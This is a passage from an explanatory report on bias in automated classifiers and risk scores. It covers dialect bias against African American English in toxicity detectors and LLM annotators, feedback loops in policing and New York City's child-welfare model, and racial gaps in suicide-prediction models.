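The activists' labels produced a ratio of 2.0, no better than the researchers' own. This suggests that hiring experts in racism may not fix label bias, although people who know about racism don't necessarily know AAE. The way researchers choose tweets may also matter. Researchers built the 2017 dataset by searching Twitter for words from a list of hate terms. Some of these words are common in AAE, so the search collected a disproportionate number of AAE tweets that contained them.

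A more recent test found much the same pattern in toxic-bert, a popular open model trained on comments from a Jigsaw competition. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran the model on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English, and the average "identity hate" score was nearly nine times as high for AAE. Ghimire also reports a higher false positive rate for AAE at every threshold between the extremes, but this assumes that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, which nobody checked. The median toxicity score for AAE was only about 0.05, so most AAE tweets scored low and a minority with high scores pulled up the average.

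### Is it the dialect or the swearing?

That minority may well be the tweets with swear words. If AAE tweets contain more swearing, or more often deal with subjects that attract abuse, a higher rate of flags might reflect the tweets' content rather than their dialect. Davidson and colleagues took this possibility seriously, and found the "-a" form of the n-word in 2.25% of their black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones, and "bitch" in 1.7% and 0.5% respectively.

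They repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained one of these words. Most of the gaps narrowed, and some reversed. Among tweets with the n-word, the classifier trained on the 2017 data marked 58% of black-aligned tweets and 65% of white-aligned tweets as hate speech, so the gap was at least in the right direction. But among tweets with "bitch", the classifier trained on Founta and colleagues' data marked 7.4% of black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned tweets as hate speech, a larger ratio than for tweets in general.

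*Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) used software to sort the content of 75,023 of Founta and colleagues' tweets into 30 topics. Most topics had little connection with either African American English (AAE) or abuse. One topic, largely casual swearing, was strongly associated with AAE, especially in tweets that annotators had called abusive. Yet its most typical tweets were not clearly meant to abuse anyone; one complained about having to be in Mississippi. A second swearing topic, which included personal attacks and pornography, became less common as the likelihood that a tweet was in AAE rose.

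In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) trained newer models on the two main datasets and replaced each swear word in about 6,000 AAE tweets with a milder word of similar meaning. The label for a tweet about a stranger who "knew about her ass" changed from offensive to normal when "ass" was replaced with "butt".

| Label (training dataset) | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
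|---|---|---|
| Offensive (2017) | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Hate speech (2017) | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Abusive (Founta) | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hate speech (Founta) | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Swearing accounts for many of the flags, but the models still labelled most of the reworded tweets offensive or abusive. Imperfect rewording explains some of this. When Harris and colleagues checked 50 tweets by hand, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning.

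They also looked at four kinds of AAE grammar, such as the habitual "be" in "he be working out", and found that tweets containing them were flagged at about the same rate as the rest. But every tweet in the sample was very likely to be in AAE, so the test compared AAE with AAE and could not detect a penalty on the dialect as a whole. When Kim and colleagues rewrote image prompts in AAE without changing their meaning, false flags from one filter doubled.

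A flag triggered by swearing may still be wrong, depending on the tool's purpose. A forum that bans bad language can reasonably remove casual swearing in any dialect, but a tool meant to find hate or aggression needs to tell whether the speaker is hostile. People who know the dialect seem to give swear words less weight when they judge hostility. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, had annotators label the emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many AAE features, they used only the labels from Black annotators who speak AAE as the correct answers. Labels from other annotators and from emotion detectors were more strongly associated with the dialect's profanity than these annotators' labels were.

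By this standard, SpanEmo, a popular emotion detector, wrongly found anger in 25% of tweets with few AAE features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o-mini made far fewer such errors overall, but its error rate was 2.8 times as high on tweets with many AAE features as on those with few. The panel had only three AAE speakers, and each of these tweets got only one or two labels. The AAE speakers marked more anger than the outsiders did, so the outsiders were not seeing more hostility in general. The only emotion the outsiders marked more often was disgust, and only in AAE tweets.

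### When a language model does the labeling

The large language models that platforms now use for labeling have learned some of the same prejudices from human writing. According to Science News' *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect*, when researchers asked chatbots directly about Black people, the answers included words such as "brilliant", but when they showed the chatbots text in AAE without mentioning race, the words included "suspicious" and "aggressive".

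In the largest test of language models as annotators, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models from nine organisations pairs of short texts with the same content, one in standard English and one in AAE. The AAE versions used documented features such as "ain't", double negatives and dropped forms of "to be". On average, the models labelled the AAE versions toxic 9 percentage points more often and angry 15 points more often. Eighteen models labelled the AAE versions toxic more often and all 19 labelled them angry more often, though only nine of the anger gaps were statistically significant on their own.

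The features Törnberg lists are grammar and spelling, so swearing cannot fully explain the bias, at least in language models. The test used only 20 pairs of messages for toxicity and anger, which Törnberg constructed from a list of features, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Developers have released newer models since the test ended in early 2026.

Names had much less effect than dialect. In otherwise identical texts, 18 of the 19 models labelled people with Black-sounding names aggressive more often, but the average gap was about one percentage point. In hiring, the models favoured applicants with Black names by 3 points but marked down AAE texts by 31. Törnberg suspects that developers have corrected the kind of bias that is easiest to check. A company that tests its annotation model by swapping names could therefore miss a serious dialect bias.

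Replacing human annotators with models also changes how errors combine. A majority vote protects against independent mistakes, because two careful annotators will usually outvote a careless one. If nearly every model errs in the same direction on AAE, a panel of five models from five companies will mostly repeat the same error. Human checks on a small sample may miss this error too. If 20 of 200 checked texts are in AAE, a gap of 9 points changes about two labels, which is easy to dismiss as noise. If the people checking do not know the dialect, they may agree with the model. In Dorn and colleagues' study, the stronger detectors agreed more with outsiders than with AAE speakers about anger, joy and disgust.

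Better prompts have not yet proved to be an easy fix. Dorn and colleagues gave language models worked examples with explanations by AAE speakers, which is roughly equivalent to telling human annotators the dialect. Overall performance barely changed, but they did not report whether the gap between dialects changed. Further training GPT-4o-mini on community histories and folk tales reduced the ratio of false anger only from 2.8 to 2.6.

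The labels can also affect later models. Developers use toxicity filters to clean the text on which they train language models, and research reviewed in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) shows that these filters remove a disproportionate amount of AAE. In major training collections, AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents. A filter that learns from annotators' misreadings can therefore remove harmless AAE from the training data of a model that someone later uses as an annotator. The bias does not always lead to stricter treatment, though. In Haq and Saldías's own tests, two open models refused fewer requests when users wrote in dialect than when they stated their race.

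### Software that reads students' writing

School monitoring software raises the same problem for children's writing. Aislinn Conrad, a social work researcher at the University of Iowa, writes in The Daily Record that Gaggle and two similar products, GoGuardian and Securly, have flagged short stories with mild violence and students' research on mental health. Some schools also use cameras and microphones to detect aggression in classrooms, and these often misclassify laughing, coughing or roughhousing as aggression. Conrad is developing a different kind of camera to detect abuse and so has a professional interest in the subject, but the complaints match what students at the Kansas school said about Gaggle.

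A false alarm can do more damage to some students than to others. Conrad cites an Associated Press investigation which found that monitoring of searches and conversations had revealed LGBTQ students' sexuality or gender identity to parents or school staff. The software may have read these messages correctly. The harm came from treating the subject as a reason to alert an adult, and marking the alert as a mistake cannot undo the disclosure. An equal false positive rate across groups would not make the system fair to these students.

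Conrad gives no rates by group for any of the three products, so we can't tell whether they are equal. The research on AAE is a good reason to worry, since students write informally and often swear without meaning harm. But it mostly covers tweets and other detectors, so it cannot show whether Gaggle over-flags Black students or by how much. To find out, a school would need to know how much harmless writing each group produced and how much of it the software flagged. It could more easily compare the share of each group's alerts that staff dismissed, but that measures precision, which also depends on each group's base rate. The result would also depend on the staff, who might misread the same messages the software did. For LGBTQ students, even this comparison would be difficult, because a school would first have to record their sexuality or gender identity, and that record could out them.

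## How agency records carry past inequity into risk scores

When a child-welfare agency builds a risk score, it trains the model on its own case files instead of hiring annotators to label families. The label for each past case is usually whether investigators substantiated an allegation, meaning they found enough evidence to support it. The score therefore predicts recorded harm, which depends on both what happens in a home and who was watching it.

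### Recorded harm and true harm

A harmful home gets into the files only if somebody notices the harm and reports it, and an investigator then agrees. Leaving mistaken records aside,

recorded rate = true rate × chance that the agency records a harmful home

Suppose two areas have 1,000 families each, and 50 homes in each area are harmful. Teachers and police call the hotline more readily in the first area, so the agency records 30 of the 50 harmful homes there and only 15 in the second. A model trained on these records puts the risk at 3% in the first area and 1.5% in the second, although the true rate is 5% in both. As with annotators' labels, testing the model on more of the same records would not reveal the error.

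Mistaken records can widen the gap. If investigators in the first area also substantiated allegations against 2% of the 950 harmless homes, they would add 19 records, and the area would look more than three times as dangerous as the second.

Suppose instead that there are no such mistakes, and the agency uses the score to plan 300 home visits a year. The true rate stays at 5% in both areas, and visitors recognise harm whenever they encounter it. If managers divide the visits in proportion to the records, visitors find 10 harmful homes among 200 in the first area and 5 among 100 in the second. The new records have the same two-to-one ratio as the old ones, and managers might well take this as proof that the model was right. If managers instead send 280 visits to the first area and only 20 to the second, visitors find 14 harmful homes in the first and 1 in the second.

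| Records to date | First area | Second area | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 30 | 15 | 2.0 |
| After a year of proportional visits | 40 | 20 | 2.0 |
| After a year of concentrated visits | 44 | 16 | 2.8 |
| After two years of concentrated visits | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |

This is a feedback loop in which a tool's flags produce the records the agency next trains it on. Proportional visits preserve the false ratio and concentrated visits increase it, even though families in both areas remain equally dangerous.

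### When a loop runs away

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out how such a cycle ends. They studied software that uses crime records to decide where police should patrol, and modelled it as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, with one colour for area A and another for area B. Every day the police draw a ball, send their one officer to the area of that colour, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

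When the two areas have equal crime rates, each colour's share of the balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with 30 balls of one colour and 15 of the other, the first colour's final share averages two-thirds. The starting ratio persists on average, as it did with the proportional visits, and the police never learn that the crime rates are equal.

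Unequal rates have a more extreme result. If the urn holds *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> balls, and an officer in each area finds a crime with probability *λ*<sub>A</sub> or *λ*<sub>B</sub>, the chance that the next new ball belongs to area A is

*n*<sub>A</sub>*λ*<sub>A</sub> / (*n*<sub>A</sub>*λ*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>*λ*<sub>B</sub>)

To learn the true rates, the police would need this chance to be *λ*<sub>A</sub> / (*λ*<sub>A</sub> + *λ*<sub>B</sub>), which does not depend on the counts of past records. Suppose the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, and the urn starts balanced. At first, B gains 11 records for every 10 in A. That lead brings B more patrols, which increase the lead. Ensign and colleagues proved that the system eventually sends the officer only to B, although B has just 52% of the crime.

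Their correction is to discard some of the records. If police go to A on 90% of days and B on 10%, they discard 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. Over 100 days, with a 10% crime rate in both areas, they would discover nine crimes in A and one in B, and keep an average of 0.9 from each. Survey statisticians get the same effect by giving less weight to observations they were more likely to collect. In the example of the 300 visits, this amounts to dividing the 10 cases by the 200 visits that uncovered them, and the 5 cases by the other 100 visits, which gives 5% both times.

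Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on data from Oakland, California, that Lum and Isaac had assembled for a 2016 simulation. Based on estimated drug use, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the area with the most recorded incidents and the rest to the area with the second most. Without the correction, the urn model sent all of them to the first area. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing product, the allocation varied widely from run to run. With the correction, both models moved towards 56.7%, though PredPol's results stayed noisy.

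Residents also report crime to police, and their reports do not depend on where the officer went. In the model, these reports weaken the loop by varying amounts but do not remove it. If reports and discoveries count equally in the 10% and 11% example, the formula gives A about 46% of the patrols, close to its correct share of 48%.

Child-welfare investigations mostly start with a call to a hotline, so a runaway loop is less likely there than in policing. But Ensign and colleagues' correction formula assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, and they warn that it may fail if they don't. If callers report one group's families more readily than another's, the error is already in the reports. An agency cannot easily reweight the reports, because it would have to know how likely each family's neighbours, doctors and teachers were to call.

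### Outcomes that nobody observed

Even an agency that never retrains its model has a gap in its data, because it learns what happened in a home only if somebody looked. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail decisions. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court or committed a crime if released. The known outcomes all come from people judges released, and estimating what the others would have done requires assumptions that the data alone cannot supply.

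Child welfare data may not distinguish unreported abuse from no abuse. Suppose the label is whether investigators substantiate abuse within the next two years. If someone abuses a child during that time and nobody calls the hotline, the training data records the child as unharmed. The model then learns to give low scores to families whose abuse goes unreported.

Retraining can make this worse. In a deliberately simple example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a decision-maker sees outcomes only for the people the model accepts, and all of those people have the same outcome. The new data never contradicts the model's rule, so training pushes the model's single parameter to the largest value allowed.

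### How much evidence comes from deployed tools

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) sorts feedback loops into five types and checks them against 27 papers. The two that matter most for child welfare are sampling loops, in which decisions change who appears in the training data, and feature loops, in which decisions change what the records contain about a person. In a feature loop, for example, an investigation of a family becomes an input to its next score.

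The evidence that such loops run away comes from mathematical models and simulations; neither Ensign and colleagues nor Lum and Isaac followed a police force over time. Evidence from tools in daily use is thin and offers little support for such loops. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context, and they were unlikely to change their decisions to match it. A score that nobody acts on cannot start a loop, but the extreme scores, which caseworkers noticed, are the most likely to start one.

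In the critical essay *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*, Washington (2025) acknowledges Eiermann's 2024 research suggesting that algorithms have not increased disparities for Black children. The records could still be biased. In the example above, proportional visits kept the ratio at two to one year after year, so a study looking for an increase would have found none.

### New York City's severe-harm model

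The Administration for Children's Services (ACS) investigates child abuse and neglect in New York City. Since May 2018 it has used a model to choose which investigations to review. On the tenth day of an investigation, the model estimates how likely each child is to be the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 24 months, and the investigation takes the score of its highest-scoring child. ACS has the staff to review about 3,000 of its roughly 50,000 investigations a year, so it reviews roughly the 6% with the highest scores, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026).

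When the model flags a case, a senior specialist may tell investigators to interview relatives and other contacts, or consult lawyers and clinical experts, steps they might otherwise have skipped. The flag itself does not open an investigation or remove a child. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* revealed that ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or caseworkers that the model flagged a case. Much of what the public knows about the model comes from ACS's internal technical audit, which The Markup obtained through a public records request.

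The model's 279 variables included the mother's age, the number and ages of the siblings, the caretaker's physical and mental health, and the family's borough, zoning area and community district. A 2026 Defector essay strongly critical of ACS also lists the state of the home, the family's "financial resource management" and whether the parent was abused as a child. The model also used the number of calls ACS had received about a child and how many minutes they lasted.

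Those calls count even when investigators find nothing, which is the usual outcome. Jasmine Mitchell, a student and singer in Brooklyn, told The Markup that ACS investigated her in 2021 and again a year later, and found both reports unfounded. She blames an ex-boyfriend for the first report and a business partner for the second. Katie Valdez, another New York mother, says caseworkers came to her home repeatedly for more than a year because of false reports from her former partner, who pleaded guilty in 2025 to filing false reports. ACS answered that state law requires it to assess the home after every report, even one it suspects is false, according to *Mother sues NYC, saying ACS harassed her family with false abuse reports* (Max, 2026). Because ACS scores every child in an active investigation, a malicious caller could raise a family's score by calling often.

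Accounts of the training data differ. The Markup describes cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. The previous year's city disclosure, NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025), lists about 142,000 observations from closed investigations from April 2014 to April 2016. Washington gives a combined range of 2009 to 2017 for this model and an older one. The dates may refer to different versions or to different stages of the same cases. In every account, the original model learned from decisions that ACS staff made before it existed.

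#### The racial gaps and the internal audit

Those decisions were very unequal by race. According to The Markup, New Yorkers report Black families to ACS at seven times the rate of white families, and Black families are 13 times as likely to have a child removed. Black people make up about 23% of the city's population, but Black children make up 52% of those ACS removes without a court order. Two Black mothers are leading a class action over such emergency removals, which they say were illegal (Lau, 2026, *Lawsuit claims ACS emergency separations specifically target Black and Brown families*).

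The Bronx Defenders (2025), who represent parents, cite a racial equity audit that ACS commissioned in 2020, in which the agency's own staff said it gave "preferential treatment to white parents". The audit relied on interviews, so it cannot measure how much bias contributed to the gap, but staff had little obvious reason to invent a complaint against their employer.

The technical audit of the model acknowledged that the training data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases" because ACS investigates some families at disproportionate rates. The model did not use race directly, but the auditors noted that variables such as geography could act as "partial proxies for race". They also warned that predictions for the highest-risk cases were more likely to be wrong than right (precision below 50%) because severe harm is rare.

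They still concluded that the model identified past cases that ended in harm more accurately than ACS's older criteria, such as a child under one or a caretaker who had abused drugs or alcohol. This is a reasonable argument for the model, since ACS needs some way to choose its 3,000 cases. But the comparison treats the agency's records as the truth, so a model can score well by predicting what ACS tends to record as well as by predicting harm.

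Marisa Kaufman, a spokesperson for ACS, told The Markup that no predictive tool is entirely free from bias. She said the agency mixes current and past data to avoid relying on historical patterns, and checks whether the model performs similarly for each racial group. ACS had also told the state comptroller that the model identified risk better than experienced caseworkers, with fewer false positives and more equal results by race. According to Vice, however, ACS could not produce logs of its bias tests for the comptroller's audit. City & State (2023) covered the audit more favourably, reporting that ACS had shown evidence of taking steps against bias. The model may well be fairer than the caseworkers, but nobody outside ACS can tell without published error rates for each group.

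ACS also has not studied whether the extra review changes how a case ends. Kaufman said an experiment would not be feasible. ACS might still get a partial answer by comparing the outcomes of cases just above and just below the cut-off, since those cases are probably much alike.

#### What changed in 2026

According to the city's March 2026 disclosure, ACS retrained the model on closed investigations from 2012 to 2022, using about 815,000 observations for training and 205,000 for testing. It also began to score families on a track called CARES, which receives a growing share of its child protection cases. ACS said it retrained the model partly because policy and practice had changed, and old records become a poor guide when an agency changes how it works.

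The new training data also include cases that the model itself influenced. From May 2018 to late 2022, it helped to decide which investigations received extra scrutiny, and the results of those investigations are now in that data. This could create a feedback loop, though probably a weak one, since reviewers looked at only about 6% of investigations. The loop could push scores up or down. A review might uncover abuse that staff would otherwise have missed, which would raise the scores of similar families later. If the review instead led to help that prevented abuse, later scores would understate the risk that such families face without help.

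ACS also changed how it tested the model. It had tested the old version on investigations from the year after the training period, but it tested the new version on data from the same years as the training data. The new test is easier because it doesn't require the model to predict outcomes in later cases, as it must in daily use. For two of its other models, ACS states that no family appears in both the training and the test data. The disclosure contains no such statement for this one.

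ACS reported six algorithmic tools for 2025, up from four the year before. One new model scores families already receiving preventive services and predicts whether a child will be the subject of an investigation that ends in a finding against the family. Another tool, from 2024, forecasts caseloads so ACS can assign staff to boroughs. This looks similar to sending patrols to the areas with the most past records, but the staff respond to reports and don't look for cases themselves.

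Outside oversight has moved more slowly. The state comptroller found in August that the city had still not finished its procedures for monitoring the accuracy and bias of AI tools, according to Smart Cities Dive. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reported that a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability was due by June, but the city had announced little beyond a budget for six positions. Meanwhile, the federal government is encouraging more agencies to adopt such models. The Administration for Children and Families' *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) promotes them as a way to make decisions more accurate and consistent, and the agency has given ten jurisdictions $6 million to advance their use.

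### Why poor families have thicker files

A parent who gets treatment at a public clinic, stays in a city shelter or claims benefits leaves a government record, while one who pays for a private therapist and rents a spare flat after a separation usually does not. A model that draws on public-service data therefore has many more facts about the first parent, and some of those facts, such as a mental health diagnosis, count as signs of risk. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the first version of the tool that predicts whether a child will be removed from home counted a family's use of public benefits.

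ACS's severe-harm model uses only the agency's own administrative data, which avoids some of this problem. But those files cover only families someone has reported, and ACS adds to them throughout a case. Washington describes caseworkers asking about money, housing, medical history and mental health while parents fear losing their children. Parents sign forms, sometimes without understanding them, that let ACS speak to their doctors. A separate ACS model that predicts repeat maltreatment uses at least 70 data points from a family assessment and at least 21 from enrolments in therapy-based services.

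Asking for help can add to a parent's child welfare file. Kassy (a pseudonym), a mother in Washington's study, went to the police to report that her child's father had assaulted her. An officer reported her to the child abuse hotline, and caseworkers arrived that night and told her to undress her baby. ACS found no maltreatment but referred her to preventive services anyway. A wealthier woman who went to a private lawyer might never have met a caseworker. Washington interviewed 13 Black parents, too few to show how often this happens, but the interviews show how these records are created.

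The imbalance harms children in wealthier families differently. A model with hundreds of facts about poor families has some basis for distinguishing dangerous homes from safe ones. It has far less data on parents who have money and no history with the agency, so it is more likely to miss abuse in their homes.

### Why deleting race does not remove it

Vice reported that ACS told the comptroller it had reduced racial disparities by removing certain racial and ethnic data. But removing such data does not correct the labels, and it leaves proxies for race in place. *Calculated Risks* (Washington, 2026) names zip code, service use and case history as proxies in an ACS model.

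The model in the two-area example never used race, but its average scores can still differ by race. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 families in the first area are Black and 200 are white, and the numbers are reversed in the second. The model scores every family in the first area at 3% and every family in the second at 1.5%. Black families then get an average score of 2.7% and white families 1.8%, although the true risk is 5% for both.

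A threshold can turn this moderate difference into a very large one. If the agency flags every score above 2%, it flags the whole first area, which contains 80% of Black families and 20% of white families. These are also the false positive rates, because harmless homes make up the same share of each group in each area. The agency misses 20% of harmful homes among Black families and 80% among white families, which are the false negative rates.

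Removing the area would help in this example because it is the only proxy. With 279 variables, many combinations carry the same information, and some of the variables also help predict danger. Removing enough of them would probably help, as it did in Ceccon and colleagues' label-flipping experiments, but it may also remove useful predictors. An agency still needs to keep data on race to check whether its errors differ by group.

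### Do the gaps reflect real differences in risk?

The two areas in the example were assumed to have equal rates of harm, but real groups may not. According to Defector, ACS attributes the variation that its technical audit found between racial groups partly to genuine differences and partly to bias. Drake and colleagues have similarly argued that part of the racial gap in child-welfare contact reflects real differences in risk linked to poverty. Poverty brings stress, bad housing and a lack of childcare, and Black families in the United States are more often poor, so the argument does not suppose that race itself makes parents dangerous. If these conditions lead to more harm, an accurate score would be higher on average for Black children, and some of the gap in reports would be a response to need.

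Baron and colleagues compared children at similar risk and still found unwarranted gaps in how the child-welfare system treated Black and white children. Need therefore cannot account for the whole difference, but this finding does not refute Drake and colleagues, who claim to explain only part of it.

Both can be right, because the ratio of two groups' recorded rates of harm is the ratio of their true rates multiplied by the ratio of their chances of getting into the records. New Yorkers report Black families seven times as often as white ones. If harm were twice as common in Black families, to take a hypothetical figure, more frequent reporting of similar situations would have to account for the remaining factor of 3.5. To find the true ratio, researchers would need a measure of harm that does not depend on who gets reported. Even injuries are an imperfect measure, because doctors and investigators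 may scrutinise the same injury more closely in a Black child.

New York's poorer districts have higher investigation rates, which could be because poverty leads to harm or because people mistake poverty for neglect. Richard Wexler, who directs the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, argues that a model can look accurate by predicting repeated mistakes, as when one caseworker confuses a family's poverty with neglect and another does the same a year later because the family is still poor. This is a serious objection to models that predict any finding against a family, since 75% of ACS cases in 2023 alleged neglect alone. It applies less to the severe-harm model, whose label covers only physical and sexual abuse. Caseworkers have some discretion in those cases too, but signs of poverty such as an empty refrigerator do not count as physical abuse.

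Whether a model makes things worse also depends on what it replaces. The Markup reports that Los Angeles County piloted a risk model from 2021, found no increase in racial bias and adopted it permanently. California's state government dropped a different model after a three-year pilot, and its report concluded that the model would not keep children safer and could increase racial bias. *A Data-Driven Simulation of the New York State Foster Care System* (2022) found that a predictive model did not necessarily improve racial equity or reduce the number of young people in care, though that result depends on the simulation's assumptions.

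The effect of a correction also depends on what causes the gap. If most of the gap comes from real differences in danger, forcing a model to flag Black and white families equally often would leave some Black children without a review they needed. If most of it comes from reporting, leaving the scores alone sends reviewers to more Black families whose children are safe and misses white children whose abuse nobody has reported.

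## Whom the detectors miss

If doctors rarely see someone, or misread that person's symptoms or injuries, the signs of danger in the medical record will be missing or wrong. A model that uses these records ranks the person's risk too low, and nobody follows up. Much of the evidence about such under-detection comes from models that predict suicide.

Some people have no relevant record. In *Who Is Getting the Help They Need?*, 55.3% of 11,018 young adults who reported suicidal thoughts in the past year had used no mental health services in that time. A tool that scores patients after mental health visits never scores these people, and its error rates don't include them as misses.

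### Suicide after a mental health visit

Yates Coley and four colleagues at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health care organisation, tested how well such models work for people who do have records. Their study, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in April 2021, covered nearly 14 million outpatient mental health visits by 1.4 million patients of seven health systems from 2009 to 2017. Patients died by suicide within 90 days of 3,143 of these visits, according to Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021). Those visits preceded 768 deaths, since one death can follow several visits.

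The researchers built two models to predict these deaths from patients' demographics, diagnoses, medications, past suicide attempts, earlier mental health care and answers to a depression questionnaire. The models were a logistic regression, which adds up weighted predictors, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can give a past attempt more weight for some patients than for others. Coley expected the random forest to be more accurate across racial groups, but it was not.

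The table gives each model's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen visit that preceded a suicide higher than one that did not. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

| Patients | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| White | 82.8% | 81.2% |
| Hispanic | 85.5% | 83.1% |
| Asian | 83.4% | 88.2% |
| Black | 77.5% | 78.6% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 59.9% | 64.2% |
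| Race not recorded | 64.0% | 67.6% |

The gaps were much wider among the patients a clinic would contact. When one model flagged the highest-scoring 5% of visits, it caught nearly half of the suicides among white patients but about 7% among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021). The second model caught 41% of suicides among white patients, 3% among Black patients and 7% among American Indian and Alaska Native patients, The Hospitalist reported.

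#### How a good average hides the misses

The results for Black patients are possible even though their AUC was at most about five points below that of white patients, because AUC measures the whole ranking and a flag depends only on the top of it.

Suppose 100 visits in each of two groups precede a suicide, and a clinic flags the top 5% of all visits. In group A, the clinic flags 50 of the 100, and the other 50 are spread evenly between the 40th and 95th percentiles of harmless visits. In group B, it flags only 7, and the other 93 are spread evenly between the 55th and 95th percentiles.

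| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides caught | 50 | 7 |
| Suicides missed | 50 | 93 |
| Harmless visits ranked below the average caught case | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmless visits ranked below the average missed case | 67.5% | 75% |
| AUC | 82.5% | 76.6% |

The AUC for group B is 0.07 × 97.5% + 0.93 × 75%, or about 77%. The model ranks most of group B's suicides fairly high, but not high enough for anyone to call the patient. If group A accounts for nine-tenths of the cases, the model has an overall AUC of about 82% and catches 46% of all cases, so its average results are almost as good as group A's.

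A model can also produce this pattern by giving everyone in group B lower scores. The AUC within the group would not change, because it compares members only with one another, but few of them would pass a threshold that applies to everyone. The logistic regression's problem with American Indian and Alaska Native patients was more basic, because it barely distinguished those at risk from the others (its AUC was about 60%). Lowering the threshold for them would mostly add false alarms.

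#### Possible causes

Coley and colleagues suggested several explanations. Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients have less access to mental health care, so there is less information about them. Clinicians are also less likely to diagnose and treat their mental health conditions when they do get care. Officials may also record some of their suicides as accidents. This last error would affect testing as well as training, since a suicide recorded as an accident cannot be counted as one the model missed.

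The study could not separate these causes. Gregory Simon, a co-author, told Psychiatric News that the sample might also have been too small. There were 768 deaths in total, so the results for the smallest groups probably depend on very few people.

Neither model was in clinical use. Kaiser Permanente's clinics used models that predict self-harm or suicide attempts rather than deaths. A similar audit of the model used in Washington State found no racial or ethnic disparities in performance. This is encouraging, but the audit could count only attempts that were in medical records.

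### Later tests elsewhere

In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) tested two published models on records from an Indian Health Service facility in the Southwest. About 94% of the patients were American Indian or Alaska Native, and the researchers expected both models to perform worse than they had elsewhere. A model from Vanderbilt University did poorly, with an AUC of 68% for suicide attempts within 90 days, compared with 66% for the facility's existing screening.

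The other model, from the Mental Health Research Network, which also supported Coley's study, had an AUC of 81%. American Indian and Alaska Native patients made only 1.1% of the visits in its original validation data, so a group's small share of the data again did not guarantee poor results. At a threshold set to catch half the attempts, this model would flag 61 visits for each one that preceded an attempt, compared with 177 for the Vanderbilt model. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* describes a model trained on the facility's own patients. Its AUC was only slightly higher, at 83%.

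These results don't refute Coley's, because they mainly concern attempts and come from a different kind of clinic. But the facility's existing screening had identified only 32% of attempts and none of the deaths, so even a model with substantial errors could miss fewer people than staff do without it.

The same network's suicide attempt models did much worse in Massachusetts. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026) applied them to 755,322 visits at UMass Memorial Health and found an AUC of 67% in primary care and 65% in mental health care. Logistic regressions trained on the hospital's own data reached 76% and 92%. The researchers seem to have split the data by visit, so some patients may appear in both the training and test sets, which would make the hospital's models look better than they are.

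Some of the newly trained models caught none of the attempts by Black patients, but the test data included only one Black patient with an attempt for primary care and twelve for mental health care. Even with three-quarters of a million visits, the hospital had too few cases to tell whether its models worked for Black patients.

A single model may also miss people because it gives each predictor the same weight for everyone. In *Subgroup-aware suicide risk prediction via functionally adaptive interaction regularized regression*, Afrose, Kazanis and colleagues (2026) let the weights differ between groups and made each group count equally in training. This narrowed the gaps between groups without reducing overall performance. But they used a national survey in which 452,344 adults answered much the same questions, so the result may not apply to patients with sparse medical records.

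A more accurate model can be less fair. *Predicting firearm suicide among US Army veterans transitioning from active service* (2026) compared a model of firearm suicide with a model of suicide by all methods. The all-methods model predicted firearm suicides better at the strictest threshold, but the firearm model was fairer by sex and race at every threshold.

### REACH VET and women veterans

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) introduced its suicide-risk model, REACH VET, nationally in early 2017. VA researcher John McCarthy explains in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that the agency developed the approach on records from 2009 to 2011, using every patient who died by suicide and 1% of those who survived each month. The first model had 381 variables, which VA reduced to 61 by dropping predictors that added little to overall accuracy. According to GovExec's *Inside VA's yearslong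 AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), the remaining variables included recent suicide attempts, emergency visits, certain medications, and diagnoses such as depression.

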